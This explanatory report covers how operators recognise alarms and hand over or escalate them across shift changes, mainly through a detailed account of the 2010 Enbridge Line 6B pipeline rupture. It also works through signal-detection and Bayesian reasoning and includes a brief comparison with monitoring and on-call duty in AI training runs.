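# Alarm Recognition and Escalation Across Shift Changes in Long-Running Operations

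## Alarms, shifts, handovers and escalation: the basic terms

Alarm recognition means understanding what a warning signal indicates about the state of the system that raised it. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority, knowledge or resources. Refineries, pipelines and large computing jobs run for longer than one person can stay awake, so the people watching them work in shifts, and a warning that appears during one shift may need a response from the next. The subject developed around industrial control rooms, which supplied most of its vocabulary.

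### The control room

A control room is where a small crew runs a plant or pipeline remotely. Sensors on the equipment measure levels, pressures, flows and temperatures. A control system collects the readings, shows them on the operator's screens and usually lets the operator start pumps or move valves. On a pipeline, this system is usually called a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. One or two operators often run an entire plant this way, as the consultancy Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* points out, and they cannot watch every reading at once. Engineers therefore give each important reading an alarm setpoint, a threshold at which the system sounds a horn and flashes a message.

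The operator first acknowledges, or accepts, the alarm, normally by pressing a key. The horn then stops and the flashing message turns steady. In *Alarm initiated activities*, the human-factors researcher Neville Stanton distinguishes four alarm states: not activated, activated but not accepted, accepted but not reset, and reset. The operator resets the alarm when they confirm that the condition that triggered it has gone. The control system records these changes in an alarm log. The crew keeps a separate shift log, in which operators write what happened, what they did about it and what is still unresolved.

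Crews commonly work three eight-hour shifts a day or two twelve-hour ones. The US federal rules for liquid pipelines, in eCFR's *Control room management*, don't prescribe either pattern, but they require each company to cap working hours and choose shift lengths and rotations that leave time for eight hours of continuous sleep. In these rules, "operator" means the company, and the person at the desk is a "controller". The company must also have a method of recording every shift change and every handover, in which one person passes information and responsibility to the next. According to PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), guidance from the US pipeline regulator, the handover requirements apply whenever control passes between people, even if the room then stands empty for part of the day. Companies must also have a procedure for coffee breaks.

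A shift lead or supervisor usually oversees the operators, sometimes with less authority than the title suggests. Under the US rules, a supervisor may tell a controller exactly what to do only if the supervisor is also a qualified controller; otherwise the supervisor may only advise on general tasks. Anyone who overrules a controller's technical decision takes control of the pipeline and is responsible for what follows, and PHMSA wants company procedures to cover cases in which the controller disagrees. Recognised authority to take a given step is called a decision right. The person who decides on a step may not be the one who carries it out. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) describes how controllers often send field staff to operate equipment.

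A shift often has an on-call manager, at home or in another building, whom the crew can telephone when something exceeds its authority. Some plants also use call-out alarms, which reach an operator by pager or telephone in addition to, or instead of, appearing on the screen.

### Alarms, alerts, events and notices

US pipeline law, in eCFR's *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline*, defines an alarm as any sound or display that indicates to a controller that equipment or a process is outside its safety limits. The standards for process plants, quoted by the safety consultancy exida in *When is an alarm not an alarm*, add that the abnormal state must be one "requiring a timely response", meaning that a person must respond within a limited time. The legal definition doesn't include this condition, so a signal can be an alarm even if nobody has to act on it.

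Other signals have other names. An event, such as a pump starting on schedule, is recorded in a database for later review and need not appear on the operator's screen. A notice, such as a report that an automatic sequence has finished a step, appears on the screen but needs no timely response. exida adds the prompt, which needs a timely response but is part of normal operation, as when a batch process waits for someone to enter a laboratory result. In plant usage, an alert concerns something abnormal but less pressing than an alarm. The OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* adopts the international standard's definition of an alert as a condition that can need evaluation "when time allows". Software and AI engineers usually use "alert" for the urgent signal that wakes somebody, which corresponds to a plant's alarm.

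An alarm that requires nothing from the operator beyond acknowledgement is a design fault. According to exida's *To be an alarm or not to be*, such a signal should not be an alarm, and Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* lists these alarms among the signs of a poor system. Operators have to read an alarm to know whether it needs action, so unnecessary alarms take the same attention as real ones. Each unnecessary alarm also gives operators a reason to expect that the next one will need no action.

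Stanton reports a field study by Kortlandt and Kragt in which most of the signals were not alarms in the strict sense, because no danger was likely to follow if the operator ignored them. The signals still had some value to operators, who used the system largely to keep track of the plant. But a notice on a separate display would give them the same information without a horn. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), a technical report from the American automation society that produced one of the alarm standards, defines alerts, prompts and notices for operators and other staff.

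### From signal to action

The British workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats the operator as one part of the alarm. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, an alarm function consists of the sensor, the annunciator (the horn, light or message), the operator's response and the equipment through which that response takes effect. When the operation outlasts the shift, people have to pass the warning on as well. The full chain then has six links:

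1. *Generated.* The sensor measures correctly, the reading crosses the setpoint, and nobody has suppressed the alarm, that is, prevented it from showing.
2. *Seen.* A person notices the signal.
3. *Recognised.* That person grasps what it means for the state of the system, including how long there is to respond.
4. *Handed over.* If the problem is still open when the shift ends, the next crew learns of it and takes responsibility for it.
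5. *Escalated.* If the people holding the problem lack the knowledge or the decision right to deal with it, they reach someone who has it.
6. *Acted on.* Someone carries out the right step, and someone checks that it worked.

Success at one link does not imply success at the next. An operator can see an alarm without recognising it, and the usual record of an alarm hides the difference. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard, defines acknowledging as an "operator action that confirms recognition of an alarm", but in practice the action does not always confirm recognition. Stanton found that when many alarms arrive together, operators may press "accept" repeatedly without reading the messages, and other researchers he cites saw operators accept a signal merely to stop the noise. On some panels, acknowledging an alarm also removes information,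 because once the flashing has stopped, nothing shows when the alarm came in or in what order.

An alarm can remain unresolved after an operator recognises it. In Stanton's account, an operator who has accepted an alarm quickly analyses it and then ignores it, watches it, tries a superficial correction or investigates the cause. Some operators try the correction first to see what happens, even when they suspect that the alarm needs investigating. Stanton's sequence (observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct, monitor, reset) describes one operator handling a problem from start to finish. It needs a handover step if the operator's shift ends before the problem is resolved, and an escalation step if the operator has no authority to make the correction.

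A warning that must pass through six links can fail often even when each link is fairly reliable. If each link works 95 times in 100 and failures are independent, the warning gets through with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so roughly one warning in four fails. Real failures are not independent, because a crew swamped with other work is more likely to miss the alarm, misread it and hand it over badly on the same evening. For the same average reliability at each link, this clustering raises the overall success rate above 0.74 but makes the bad evenings much worse. Regulators do not assume that alarms are highly reliable. HSE has a "low integrity" class for alarm functions that fail on one demand in ten or more often, and such an alarm can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

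### A worked example: the filling tank

In an invented example, the level in a 10-metre-high storage tank is rising by 0.3 metres an hour because an inlet valve has not closed. The level reaches the high-level alarm's setpoint of 8.5 metres at 17:20, forty minutes before the day crew leaves at 18:00. The tank will overflow at 22:20, five hours after the alarm. Closing the valve by hand disturbs the unit upstream, so the shift lead must agree to it. A technician then needs 30 minutes to reach the valve and close it.

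The operator therefore has until 21:50 to give the order. In the standard, the allowable response time is the longest interval between the alarm and the operator's corrective action that still avoids the consequence. Here it is four and a half hours. A second, independent sensor raises a "high-high" alarm at 9.7 metres, which the level reaches at 21:20.

If no link fails, the day operator understands the alarm, rings the shift lead and sends the technician at 17:30. The valve is shut by 18:00, with the level at 8.7 metres. The table gives six other evenings, each with one failed link.

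| Link that fails | What happens | When someone picks it up | Level | Time to overflow | Time left to give the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | The main level sensor sticks at 8.4 m and no alarm appears | 21:20, at the high-high alarm | 9.7 m | 1 h | 30 min |
| Seen | The day operator is on the telephone and never looks at the message | 18:00, when the night operator reads the list of active alarms | 8.7 m | 4 h 20 min | 3 h 50 min |
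| Recognised | The day operator acknowledges the alarm, believing that a planned transfer is about to end | 20:00, when the night operator writes down the tank levels | 9.3 m | 2 h 20 min | 1 h 50 min |
| Handed over | The day operator finds the open valve but forgets to mention it; the night operator sees an acknowledged alarm and assumes that a repair is under way | 20:30, when the night operator rings the day operator at home | 9.45 m | 1 h 50 min | 1 h 20 min |
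| Escalated | The night operator understands the problem at 18:00 and pages the shift lead, who does not answer for three hours | 21:00, when the lead calls back | 9.6 m | 1 h 20 min | 50 min |
| Acted on | With the lead's consent the night operator sends the technician at 20:15, and the technician closes the neighbouring tank's valve | 21:20, at the high-high alarm | 9.7 m | 1 h | 30 min |

Overlooking an alarm entirely seems the most careless failure, but it is the least serious of the three. The alarm is still flashing when the night operator sits down, so the delay is only forty minutes. If the day operator acknowledges the alarm but misunderstands it, the delay is two hours longer, because by 18:00 the alarm is silent and steady and someone seems to be dealing with it already. Using the wrong valve is worse still, because everyone involved believes the problem is over, and without the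 second sensor nothing would prompt them to look until the tank overflowed. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) includes a way of knowing when the situation has returned to normal among the things a person responding to an alarm needs.

On each of these evenings there is still time to save the tank, but two failures together can use up that time. If the night operator first understands the alarm at 20:00 and the shift lead then takes three hours to answer, the call comes at 23:00, forty minutes after the overflow. The same three-hour delay was survivable when it began at 18:00. HSE (2001) gives a method for judging whether a control room has enough staff, which includes checking whether an operator's longest absence exceeds the shortest time in which a problem can become unrecoverable. An absence that is acceptable when the alarm sounds may be too long later in the incident, once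 earlier delays have used up some of the available time.

### The counterparts in AI work

In AI development, the long-running operation may be a training run, the weeks or months of computing in which a model's parameters adjust to data, or an evaluation, a set of tests of what a model can and will do. It may also be an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code shell or a browser. Ordinary software checks catch hardware faults and numerical trouble. Developers add monitors, automated systems that review what a model does, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raise alerts. A severe enough alert goes out as a page to an on-call responder, a person who is not watching continuously but must answer. Many AI teams rotate on-call duty instead of staffing a continuous watch, so between pages there may be nobody at a screen to notice a slow change that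 has not yet crossed a threshold. The closest equivalent in a plant is the call-out alarm. If a call-out goes unanswered at a plant with a crew on site, someone is still in the control room, but on an on-call rota the next person to see the alert may be a backup responder or whoever logs in the following morning.

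## A pipeline leak missed by three shifts: Line 6B, Michigan, 2010

On the evening of Sunday 25 July 2010, a 30-inch crude-oil pipeline called Line 6B split open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge, the Canadian company that owned the line, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, where the first alarms appeared within seconds. The staff took more than 17 hours to learn that the pipe had broken, and restarted the line twice in that time. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. The main account is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

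The pipe failed because cracks had grown in corroded steel under a loose coating. A 2005 inspection had detected six crack-like defects in the segment that broke, but Enbridge did not repair them. The control-centre staff could not have prevented the rupture, but their decisions largely determined how much oil escaped. The system raised the alarms and people saw them, but the later steps of recognition, handover, escalation and action all failed.

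### Column separation and the leak alarm

A liquid pipeline normally runs full. If the pressure at some point falls low enough for the oil to turn to vapour, a gap forms and splits the column of liquid, which pipeline staff call column separation. It usually happens on high ground, where the pressure is lowest, and often when a line is stopping or starting. Operators raise the pressure, by pumping harder from upstream or closing a valve downstream, until the gap fills.

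A rupture can produce very similar readings. Pressure falls, and less oil arrives at the far end than went in. Pumping harder corrects column separation, but if the pipe has ruptured it sends more oil out through the hole.

Enbridge's leak-detection software, the Material Balance System (MBS), used live readings to calculate how much oil should be flowing through each section of the line and compared the result with the flow meters. If the difference exceeded a threshold, the operator received an alarm labelled 5-minute, 20-minute or 2-hour, with the 5-minute alarm indicating the largest leak. A specialist, the MBS analyst, was responsible for interpreting these alarms. Enbridge had created the post only in July 2008, and at least one operator and one shift lead told investigators that they had no training in the software.

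The MBS had two weaknesses that mattered at Marshall. Its alarms cleared when a line shut down, because the oil had stopped flowing, even if the pipe still had a hole in it. The software also modeled the line as full of liquid, so analysts treated it as unreliable whenever it showed column separation. According to NTSB, however, the software reported any large void in the line as column separation, including a void left by a rupture. A big enough leak could therefore produce the indication that led analysts to disbelieve the leak alarm.

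### The 10-minute rule

Enbridge had confused the two conditions before. In March 1991 its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and the Edmonton staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments. They pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour, and the spill reached 1.7 million gallons. Afterwards the company adopted what its staff called the 10-minute rule. If an operator could not explain abnormal pressure or flow readings within ten minutes, staff had to shut down and isolate the line until someone could explain them.

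By 2010 the ten-minute limit appeared in several procedures. The procedure for suspected column separation applied the limit even when staff thought they knew the reason for the separation. If the column had not recovered after ten minutes, the operator had to stop the line and close its valves, and the shift lead had to get field staff to check for a leak. If they found none, the line could restart only with the on-call supervisor's permission.

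Another procedure listed "leak triggers", which included a sudden pressure drop, an active MBS alarm, and a pump station shutting itself down as pressure fell. With one or two triggers, the operator had ten minutes to rule out a leak. Three triggers required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to the field. A further procedure required staff to treat a leak as confirmed if the volumes entering and leaving the line differed by more than 10%, or if an imbalance occurred without a matching rise in pressure.

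Managers had great confidence in the 10-minute limit. They believed the pumps would stop soon enough to limit the damage from a rupture, even in a remote place.

### Shift A: alarms during a planned shutdown

Shifts changed at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time, two hours ahead of Edmonton. Near the end of its Sunday shift, Shift A began a routine ten-hour shutdown of Line 6B to suit a delivery schedule. The operator was also responsible for three other lines. He had 29 years' experience but was requalifying after six months' leave, with an equally experienced mentor overseeing his work.

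He began turning off pumps at 5:55 p.m. Two minutes later he raised the pressure setting on a valve at Stockbridge, downstream of Marshall. The pipe broke at 5:58, just beyond the Marshall pump station.

The station shut itself down, and three alarms appeared almost together: invalid pressure, low pressure on the inlet side of the pumps, and station shutdown. In the same few seconds, the operator sent the station a stop command, as he had already planned to do. By 6:03 he had received six more invalid-pressure alarms, another low-pressure alarm and a 5-minute MBS alarm. Enbridge classed the MBS alarm as severe, so he told his shift lead, who contacted the MBS analyst.

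The analyst had been in the post for 18 months and had never operated a pipeline. At 6:05 he called the operator and told him that column separation near Marshall had caused the alarm. The alarm cleared within minutes, and nobody discussed it again that shift. The operator and his mentor separately told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero.

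The planned shutdown gave everyone a harmless explanation for the falling pressure and hid a breach of procedure. By 6:03, shift A had three leak triggers, which required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to the field. The operator was already shutting the line down, but nobody made the calls, the only part of the procedure that would have changed anything.

### Shift B: a handover and two restarts

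Shift B took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge's procedure listed information that outgoing staff had to pass on, but they did so by word of mouth and the company required no written record, so investigators had to rely on the participants' memories. Each shift had two leads, whom the NTSB report identifies by number. Lead B1 told investigators he had heard nothing about the shutdown, the coming restart, the MBS alarm or the inspection tool then inside the pipe. The shift B operator had heard about the restart and the tool, and knew that valves at the Niles pump station were closed because of the tool, but he said nobody had mentioned the alarms.

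The operator had therefore received an explanation for a difficult restart, but not the evidence against it. Because the Niles pumps were out of use, he expected low pressure further down the line and did not question the readings at Marshall. The line was due to stand idle until 4 a.m., so the crew had more than seven hours to run a check without delaying any oil.

At 9:25 p.m., a Marshall resident called 911 to report a very strong odour of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Firefighters searched with gas detectors, found nothing and left at 10:54. Seven more calls followed over the next 14 hours, and dispatchers told callers that the fire department had already investigated. Neither the firefighters nor the dispatchers contacted Enbridge.

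The operator restarted Line 6B at 4:04 a.m. The first 5-minute MBS alarm came at 4:12. The analyst on duty, who had spent 20 years as a pipeline operator, attributed it to column separation. After the call he realised that the software did not reflect the closed valves at Niles, which gave him another reason to distrust it.

By 4:24 the operator had received two more MBS alarms and reported that the pressure downstream of Marshall was below 1 psig (pounds per square inch above the surrounding air). The 10-minute rule now required a shutdown. Lead B2 and the analyst told him to keep pumping, and he started a larger pump.

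A second operator then told lead B1 about a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for comment in May. It covered starting a line with a *known* column separation. The operator would first calculate how long the gap would take to fill, and the ten-minute limit would start only after that time had passed. Staff had used the draft once before, on a line that they had deliberately drained into storage tanks, so they knew that there was a gap and why. On Line 6B the crew was only guessing that there was a gap, and the draft let them extend the time limit that was meant to test that guess.

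Lead B1 estimated that the line needed about 20 minutes to refill. The draft called for this calculation before startup. Counted from 4:04, the 20 minutes plus another ten would have ended at 4:34, but the pumps ran until 5:03. The pressure leaving Marshall never exceeded 3 psig.

During the run the operator told his counterpart at the Sarnia terminal, where the oil was supposed to arrive, that the line must have drained badly, "or else I'm leaking". The counterpart replied, "Well, either way it'll be fun", according to extracts from the telephone transcripts published by the Canadian news site The Tyee (2012). At about 5:00 the operator reported that the estimated time had run out. Lead B1 confirmed with Sarnia how little oil had arrived and ordered the shutdown.

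At 6:35 lead B2 phoned the on-call supervisor, who brought the analyst into the call. The supervisor said it could be a leak or column separation. When asked whether the alarm was valid, the analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor replied, "To me it sounds like you need to try again and monitor it."

The word "false" mattered because the control centre's procedures let staff restart a line without approval after a false alarm, but required permission from the on-call supervisor or regional management after a valid one. The analysts' own flowchart used neither term. Under the flowchart, they were to report that the software showed column separation and was therefore unreliable, and to leave the decision on starting to the operator. In the control centre, "false" meant that there was no leak, whereas an unreliable alarm gives no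 information about whether there is one.

At 7:09, the operator told the Sarnia terminal operator that he was about to try again. The Tyee quotes the terminal operator as asking, "Are you actually serious?" He told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst that morning. He said he dropped the matter because the analyst dismissed his concerns and he had other problems to deal with.

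The second run lasted from 7:20 to 7:52. More 5-minute and 20-minute MBS alarms appeared, and the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 psig. Just before going off shift, the operator told the Sarnia operator that it looked like a leak to him and added, "Something about this feels wrong."

### Shift C: a doubt, a refusal and a telephone call

Two people on duty on Monday morning, the MBS analyst from shift A and the supervisor who had taken the 6:35 call, had already accepted column separation as the explanation. At the handover, the new shift leads learned of the presumed column separation.

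The new operator, who had six years' experience, questioned the missing volume. By 8:46 he had told both leads that he had previously started Line 6B without the Niles station, which weakened the main explanation for the failed restarts. He also looked back through the control system's records, found the large pressure drop at Marshall during Sunday's shutdown, and immediately told lead C1. This information had been available since the previous evening.

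At 10:16 lead C2 rang Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago and asked whether to send someone to walk the line near Marshall. The manager said he wouldn't think so. He suspected the computer or the instruments, and argued that in such good weather somebody would have noticed a rupture and smelled it. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said. He was content for the control centre to restart the line.

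People had been calling 911 for 13 hours before a gas-utility worker rang the control centre's emergency number at 11:17 to report oil running into a creek. Staff closed the valves on either side of the break within a minute. An employee from Enbridge's maintenance shop in Marshall confirmed the oil at 11:41, 24 minutes after the call. If staff had asked the shop to check the line at 10:16, an employee might have found the leak before 11:00.

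### What could have distinguished a leak from a gap

The rupture was discovered after 17 hours and 19 minutes, but most of the oil escaped because of two pumping runs that lasted 59 and 32 minutes. NTSB estimates that these 91 minutes of pumping put 683,436 gallons into the broken line, or 81% of the 843,444 gallons released. The remaining 160,000 gallons or so escaped over nearly 16 hours. If anyone had recognised the rupture before the first run began at 4:04 a.m., even ten hours late, about four-fifths of the spill could have been avoided.

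At the end of the first run, the operator reported an inflow of about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. At that rate, the pumps would have moved about 370,000 gallons into the line in 56 minutes, so about 300,000 gallons, or roughly 80% of the oil, were missing. Enbridge's procedure treated a 10% difference as a confirmed leak.

Column separation could have accounted for the missing volume alone. A 30-inch pipe holds about 187,000 gallons a mile, so 1.6 miles of completely empty pipe could have held the oil. But lead B1's estimate of 20 minutes, at the same flow, implied a gap of only 132,000 gallons. More than twice that much oil was missing, and the pressure had barely changed.

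| Observation | If column separation | If a rupture | On Line 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBS alarm while oil is flowing | Likely | Likely | Repeated alarms |
| Alarm clears after shutdown | Yes | Yes | Cleared within minutes on Sunday |
| Less oil arrives than enters | Yes, until the gap fills | Yes, for as long as the pumps run | Roughly 80% missing |
| Location | Usually high ground | Anywhere | Nearly flat, with no rise above 100 feet before the next station |
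| Pressure as pumping continues | Recovers once the gap fills | Stays low | Never above 4 psig |

The staff mostly discussed the alarms and the missing oil, which were consistent with either a gap or a rupture. The pressure under continued pumping could distinguish the two. A gap would eventually fill and the pressure would recover, whereas with a rupture the pressure could stay low however long the pumps ran. Lead B1's 20-minute estimate was in effect a prediction, and when it failed, the crew should have dropped the gap explanation. Instead, they stopped the pumps, still believing there was a gap, and tried pumping again two hours later.

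Waiting for the pressure to recover was risky, because it meant pumping thousands of gallons a minute into a line that might be broken. Checking the elevation profile and the records carried no such risk, and they would have shown a sudden pressure loss at a place where column separation was unlikely. In the previous year, only three MBS alarms on Line 6B had been attributed to column separation, all with the gap at the Marysville terminal, much further downstream. NTSB found that the operators on shifts A and B accepted the analysts' explanation without examining the terrain, the pressure history or the alarm history.

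### The NTSB's analysis of the control centre

According to the NTSB, the MBS analyst led the team in practice, although he had no authority over anyone in it. He supplied the explanation and the plan, which was to start again with more pumping power, and the on-call supervisor deferred to him. The investigators compare this with a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, where a captain just back from a long absence relied on his first officer to navigate on the ground. Enbridge had not trained operators, analysts, shift leads and supervisors together. Its operators trained individually, with instructors playing the parts of their colleagues.

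The report says that the analyst exceeded his responsibilities, but Enbridge had defined them poorly. The control centre's procedures led staff to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false" from him, while his flowchart left the decision to the operator. Shift A's mentor told investigators that the analyst's job had grown over a few years, from checking whether the software worked to determining whether a line should be shut down. The shift leads provided little technical check. Enbridge chose them largely for their skill in managing people, at a time when the number of operators had grown from 89 to 117 in three and a half years. The shift B operator said he assumed that they knew at least as much as he did.

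Training also left the staff poorly prepared to recognise a rupture. Few had seen one outside the annual simulator exercises, which did not reproduce MBS alarms. Column separation was more familiar. The shift B analyst said it accounted for three of every five calls he received in a typical shift. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz said that leak alarms are false 99 times in 100. His figure is a rule of thumb about the industry, not a measurement of Enbridge's system.

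Such experience made the analysts' first guess reasonable, but it did not justify treating the guess as certain. If only one such alarm in 100 signals a rupture, the expected harm from a restart is still one hundredth of a major spill, while a check requires some hours of delay and a drive along the pipeline. As the NTSB observes, Enbridge's procedures did not ensure that staff always ruled out a leak first, even though the consequences of a rupture were far worse than those of a delay.

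The written procedures also had gaps. The list of leak triggers left out two of the clearest signs on shift B, the failure to build pressure and the large volume difference. A separate procedure covered volume differences, but different groups had written the instructions for operators and analysts, and the wording did not match. Management also had not forbidden staff to use unapproved drafts.

Operators broke the 10-minute rule largely out of habit. One told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding it. If they believed that a line had column separation, they kept pumping until the pressure returned. The investigators call this a "culture of deviance", borrowing from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which each tolerated departure from a requirement made the next one easier. Pumping had presumably restored the pressure on most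 earlier occasions, and each success would have made the limit seem more like a formality. Meanwhile, managers still expected any spill to be small because of the limit.

The report also criticises the staff for treating the lack of calls from Marshall as evidence that the pipe was intact. A lack of calls is evidence only if people nearby would recognise the smell of crude oil, know whose pipeline it came from and ring the right number. In a 2009 survey of people living near several companies' pipelines, 23% described themselves as very well informed about local pipelines.

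It is still unclear whether fatigue contributed. The night staff had kept regular schedules for at least two days, but investigators had no detailed record of when the staff had slept. The second restart began in the last hour of a 12-hour night shift.

### The regulators' response

In its *Notice of Probable Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2012), the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, accused Enbridge of breaking pipeline rules. PHMSA's *Enforcement Action Details* lists 24 items in the case. Eleven came under the rule on the company's manual of procedures, four were about managing the pipe's condition, four about accident reporting and only one about staff qualifications. PHMSA proposed a penalty of $3,699,200, which Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* described as a record.

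Enbridge filed a response on 10 August 2012, and the final order on 7 September left the penalty unchanged. PHMSA collected the full amount, about 0.5% of what the clean-up had cost by then. NTSB also listed PHMSA's ineffective oversight of control-centre procedures among the factors that contributed to the accident.

The investigators asked Enbridge to train control-centre staff in teams twice a year, using both the main control displays and the MBS, and to make leak detection work during starts and stops. They also wanted the regulator to extend its qualification tests to everyone involved in operating decisions. The existing rules required operators to prove their competence every three years, but didn't require this of the analysts and supervisors who could persuade them to restart a line.

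Canada's National Energy Board, which had authority over the Edmonton control room, also concluded that Enbridge misread a series of alarms and did not follow approved procedures. On 16 May, the National Energy Board (2013) ordered the company to file details within 30 days of the changes it had made to its safety programmes.

### Recognition, handover and escalation

Recognition failed first, and repeatedly. On Sunday evening, after the first restart, and again on the 6:35 call, an analyst explained the leak alarm as column separation, and the people responsible for the line accepted that explanation. The shift B operator came closest to recognizing the leak, twice saying aloud that he might have one. Enbridge gave operators the authority to stop a line for any safety reason, but he was less experienced than the analyst and both shift leads, and he kept pumping until the first run had lasted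 an hour.

The two handovers failed differently. The Sunday evening handover left out the fact that the leak alarm first sounded before anyone closed the valves at Niles. If shift B had known this, it could not have blamed the valves for that alarm. The night analyst might still have blamed the shutdown, so a complete handover would have made a different result more likely but not certain. On Monday morning, the incoming leads did hear about the problem, but they heard it described as column separation. The shift C operator made progress by going back to the original readings.

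Staff escalated the problem several times without bringing in an independent judgement. The on-call supervisor had the authority to decide on the restart but, in NTSB's view, lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the analyst, and he relied on the analyst even though the analyst's explanation was in doubt. The Sarnia operator raised his concern with three people and had nowhere obvious to take it when they disagreed. Lead C2 took the concern outside the control room and rightly raised a physical inspection with the regional manager, but he put it as a question and accepted the answer. Enbridge's column-separation procedure had required that inspection since the first restart failed to restore the pressure within ten minutes, about six hours earlier.

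## Why operators see an alarm and do not recognise what it means

The staff running Line 6B acknowledged the leak alarms and discussed them for hours without recognising a rupture. Three separate mental steps come between a signal and a correct response. Detection is noticing the signal, recognition is understanding what it means about the state of the system, and diagnosis is finding the cause.

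In an example from Stanton, an operator is filling a tank through a pipe when an alarm indicates that the pump has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the vessel feeding it may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or somebody may have left a valve closed. The operator detects the alarm by hearing it, recognises the condition by understanding that the pump will soon be ruined if it keeps running, and diagnoses the problem by working out which of the four causes is responsible. The operator can save the pump by stopping it, without a diagnosis. A confident wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than none, because the operator may then keep the pump running.

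Operators can also look straight at an abnormal value and do nothing. Moray and Rotenberg, whose experiments Stanton reviews, give three possible reasons: the evidence is too weak to suggest an action, the operator is busy with another fault, or the operator does not see the value as abnormal. Moray had argued earlier that people who know a system well may be worse at noticing that something is wrong, because they predict the readings from experience and stop checking the current ones.

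### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes how well any detector, whether a sensor or a person, separates faults from normal running. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Fault present | Fault absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct rejection |

Readings fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so the range of normal readings usually overlaps with the range of faulty ones. Suppose that a reading averages 0 in normal running and 3 during a fault, and that in both states it varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The choice of setpoint then fixes both error rates:

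| Setpoint | Faults that raise the alarm | Normal readings that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.3% |

The detector's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations (here 3). The setpoint is the detector's criterion. Moving it reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a higher d′, from a better sensor or a second, independent measurement.

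The operator who reads the alarm is a second detector, with their own criterion for when to act. If an operator acts on only 80% of the alarms from the middle row, regardless of which are real, they catch about 75% of the plant's faults instead of 93%.

### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

In an invented example, an alarm checks a pipeline for leaks once an hour, and a leak is present in one hour out of 1,000. The alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a leak and in 2% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, the 100 hours with a leak produce 99 alarms, and the 99,900 hours without one produce 1,998. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms (4.7%) are real.

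Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is a leak divided by its probability if there is none, which here is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. The alarm therefore raises the odds of a leak from 1:999 to about 1:20. Making the alarm catch every leak would barely help, since the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 33%.

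The argument for checking Line 6B before a restart applies to any alarm that is probably false. If a missed leak costs M and a needless check costs F, checking is worthwhile whenever the odds of a leak exceed F/M. If a missed leak costs 1,000 times as much as a needless check, the threshold is 1 to 1,000, and odds of 1 to 20 are fifty times that threshold.

### Ten alarms that add nothing

Repeated alarms do not help an operator distinguish a leak from a harmless condition that is equally likely to produce them. Suppose the odds of a leak against the harmless condition are 1 to 20, and each further alarm is 90% likely under either explanation. Each alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so after ten more alarms the odds are still 1 to 20. The repetition does rule out a momentary electronic glitch, so the operator can be sure that there is either a leak or the harmless condition, but not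 which.

Suppose the operator then pumps for twenty minutes and the pressure does not recover. If this is 80% likely with a leak and 2% likely with the harmless condition, the likelihood ratio is 40. The odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a leak, a probability of 67%. Had the pressure recovered, the probability would have dropped to about 1%. The pressure reading changes the odds this much because its likelihood differs so sharply between the two explanations, whereas alarms that are equally likely under either explanation would not change the odds, however many sounded.

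Operators explain alarms away like this in practice. In *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) observed six operators in a London control room that supplies electricity to railway lines. They recorded 22 alarms in 18 hours, and the operators had expected 11 of them because of testing or maintenance on the track. The operators used the main operational display in 52% of the 15-second intervals recorded during unexpected alarms, compared with 22% during expected ones. For expected alarms they mostly used the telephone, largely to confirm details with the maintenance team.

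This saves effort when the explanation is correct. But the operators also described real faults that colleagues had attributed to engineering work in the same area, and they thought the risk was greatest at night, when maintenance causes most alarms. The study is small and relies partly on operators' accounts of themselves, so it can't establish how often such mistakes happen, but it does show how they arise. A planned job makes an alarm likely whether or not there is also a fault, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a fault. An operator who doesn't check further, as is usual with an expected alarm, has no other evidence.

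### Distrust learned from false alarms

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones have proved false. In experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz describes in *Cry Wolf* (1984), researchers warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled it. The next warning frightened the volunteers less.

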